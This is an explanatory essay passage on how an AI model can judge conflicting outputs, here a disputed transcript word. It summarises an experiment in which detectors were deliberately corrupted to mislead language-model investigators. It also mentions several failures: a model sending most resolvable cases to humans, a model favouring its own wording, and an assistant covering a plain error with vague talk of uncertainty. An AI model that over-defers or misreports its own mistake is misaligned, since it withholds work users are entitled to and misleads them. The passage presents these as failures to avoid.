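The assistant's text log might also omit some of what the user heard. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated voice mode still occasionally produced unintended sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. The assistant can therefore say that its log contains "fifteen", but it can't say that the user misheard without the recording.

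The assistant may not have the log either. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what is missing. An assistant that no longer has its earlier reply should say so instead of reconstructing it. If the user only wants to know the price, the museum's website is a better source than the log or the recording.

#### A second chatbot's answer

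A user might paste in another chatbot's opinion that the speaker must have said "spices". Neither system has heard the talk, so neither is a specialist that the other should defer to. It would also be arbitrary for the assistant to keep its own answer just because it came first.

The second answer adds little unless it contains something the assistant can check. If the chatbot's answer includes the detail that the museum's programme lists the talk under "The spice trade", the assistant can look up the programme, and that listing might change the odds more than another transcript would. The listing would be just as useful if the user had found it without a chatbot.

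Reasoning from how the output was made gives the most sensible result in all three situations, but it doesn't require a fresh judgement each time. Simple defaults cover many cases. The assistant can accept the transcript if the disputed wordings sound different and only the recogniser had the audio, use the log for what the assistant composed, and check the recording when the dispute is between near-homophones.

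### A tested procedure for contradictory tools

An experiment from October 2026 supports this use of fixed rules, although it concerns computer security, not speech. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied language models that investigate network traffic using reports from four automatic detectors, each of which gives a label and a confidence score. The model classifies each connection as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, or passes it to a human analyst.

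Zhang made some of the detectors report the same wrong label, with confidence scores copied from cases they had labeled correctly. Nothing in a false report showed that it was false. The proposed method then handles each connection in four steps.

1. Count the detectors that support each label, ignoring their confidence scores.
2. Measure the conflict, which is one minus the share of detectors that support the leading label.
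3. Compare the raw traffic data with known examples of each label. The detectors can't influence this check.
4. Accept the leading label if the conflict is no more than 0.25 and the check supports it. Otherwise, review the case.

The check in step 3 gives each label a score:

Score = distance to the nearest known example of any other label / distance to the nearest known example of this label

Suppose a connection is part of an attack, and two of four detectors identify the attack correctly while the other two label the connection harmless. The conflict is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so the case goes to review. If the nearest known example of that attack is at distance 2 and the nearest example of anything else is a harmless connection at distance 5, the attack label scores 5/2 = 2.5 and the harmless label scores 2/5 = 0.4. If three detectors had labeled the connection harmless, the conflict would be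 only 0.25, but the case would still go to review because the check would contradict the vote.

In one version of the method, a fixed rule reviews the case. It picks whichever of the two leading labels has the higher score, or passes the case to a human if neither scores above 1. In the other version, a language model is given the scores and reviews the case. The table gives accuracy, counting cases passed to a human as errors. The ranges cover two ways of choosing which detectors to corrupt.

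| Method | No detectors wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71–72% | 28–31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B reading the reports | 100% | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reading the reports | 97% | 50–54% | 16–21% | 0% |
| New method, fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| New method, Qwen reviews | 100% | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| New method, Llama reviews | 100% | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |

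The fixed rule did at least as well as the language models unless three of the four detectors were wrong. It probably did worse in that case because one detector can only report "anomalous". When that was the only detector that was right, none of the four identified the attack.

Without the new method, the models mostly relied on how many detectors agreed. When they adopted a false label, they cited this number in 95% of their explanations. A higher confidence score on a single wrong report didn't make the models accept it more often, but it did make them pass more cases to a human. Qwen passed 1% of cases to a human when the wrong detector reported 50% confidence and 13% when it reported 99%.

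An earlier version of the method gave more weight to detectors that seemed reliable, judging partly by how well they agreed with one another. When the same two detectors were wrong throughout, their agreement made them look almost perfectly reliable, and the right label reached the final two in only 60% of cases, compared with 99.5% when every detector counted equally. A user who decides that an app is reliable because two similar apps agree with it runs the same risk.

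The results depend heavily on the independent check, which was right every time when used alone. The experiment therefore shows the value of a perfect check more than the value of the steps around it. When Zhang mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the known examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. When all four detectors were right, or only one was wrong, the new method then repeated the check's mistakes. Treating the check as a fifth vote was more accurate in those cases, at 98% or higher. When two or three detectors were wrong, the new method was again more accurate.

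When a transcript is disputed, the independent check is a person who listens to the recording without having read either version. If the recording is clear, that person's report should outweigh any number of transcription apps. If the recording is poor, the choice is harder, because the listener and the apps may all be wrong.

The method is untested on speech. Zhang used traffic from a 2017 laboratory network, introduced the errors artificially, and tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters. An attacker who altered the traffic itself could also mislead the check.

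### Questions worth asking

An assistant that reasons from how a line was made needs some facts about it. Six questions cover most of them.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which system produced the line, and with what settings? | Some products polish the wording. If the user gave the app a list of expected terms that included "spices", the line is worth much less. |
| What audio did it have? | A file from the speaker's microphone is better than a phone recording from the back of the hall. |
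| Who spoke? | Some accents bring two words closer together for a recogniser. With several speakers, the name beside the line may also be wrong. |
| Do the disputed words sound alike? | If they don't, the transcript may be enough to settle the matter. |
| Is a second system truly separate? | Two apps may run the same model, and a chatbot that has read the first transcript isn't an independent witness. |
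| What turns on the answer? | This decides whether anyone should spend time checking. |

The assistant can often answer several of these questions itself. It can compare "species" with "spices", and it can usually tell whether it received sound or text. The user may have already named the app.

An assistant can estimate roughly whether a check is worthwhile. In the worked example, the transcript left a 47% chance that the speaker said "spices", so a summary with "species" has a 47% chance of being wrong. Suppose it takes five minutes for someone to listen to the clip. If the summary is for the user's private notes and a wrong word would take one minute to fix later, the expected time lost by not checking is 0.47 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. If the museum is about to print the summary and a correction would take an hour, the expected loss is 28 minutes, and even a check that removed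 only half the risk would save 14 minutes on average.

### A sample reply

Suppose the assistant worked from an earlier automatic transcript, and the rest of the talk was about animals. It might reply:

> Your app's transcript has "spices" where my summary has "species". I didn't have the recording. I worked from an earlier automatic transcript that has "species", and the two words sound very similar. I shouldn't have presented "species" as certain. I still lean slightly towards it because the rest of the talk is about animals, but you may well be right. If the exact word matters, someone who hasn't seen either version could listen to that sentence.

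In this reply, the assistant admits that a second recogniser produced a different word and that the summary was worded too confidently. It doesn't agree that the speaker said "spices", because the transcript doesn't establish that, or call the app unreliable, because it has no grounds to. The user gets an answer straight away and can ignore the suggestion at the end.

### Objections

These steps may burden a user who only wanted a summary. Both developers share this concern: OpenAI tells its models to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and Anthropic wants Claude to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Zhang's experiment shows that caution can also be a failure. When honest detectors disagreed, Llama passed 63% of the cases to a human, although simple statistical methods could resolve at least 99% of them correctly. An assistant should therefore answer first, state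 its assumptions, and ask at most one question, only if the answer could change its reply.

An assistant might also doubt a rival's output because it comes from a rival. The Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. That rules out a commercial motive, but a model could still favour its own wording out of habit. A user can test for this by opening a new conversation and presenting the same two lines without saying which system wrote which. If the assistant's preference changes when the labels are removed, it was relying at least partly on the labels. The questions above also help, provided the assistant applies them to its own source, which in the museum case is also an automatic transcript.

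The most serious objection is that talk of uncertainty can hide a plain mistake. Suppose the assistant's source says "spices", but the assistant accidentally wrote "species" in the summary. A reply about near-homophones and poor acoustics would mislead the user even if every sentence in it were true. In its constitution, Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats it as a breach of honesty.

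The assistant can avoid this by rereading its source before it discusses anyone else's. If the source has "spices", the assistant misreported it, whatever the speaker said. The right reply is then much shorter: "The transcript you gave me has 'spices'. I got it wrong, and I've corrected the summary."
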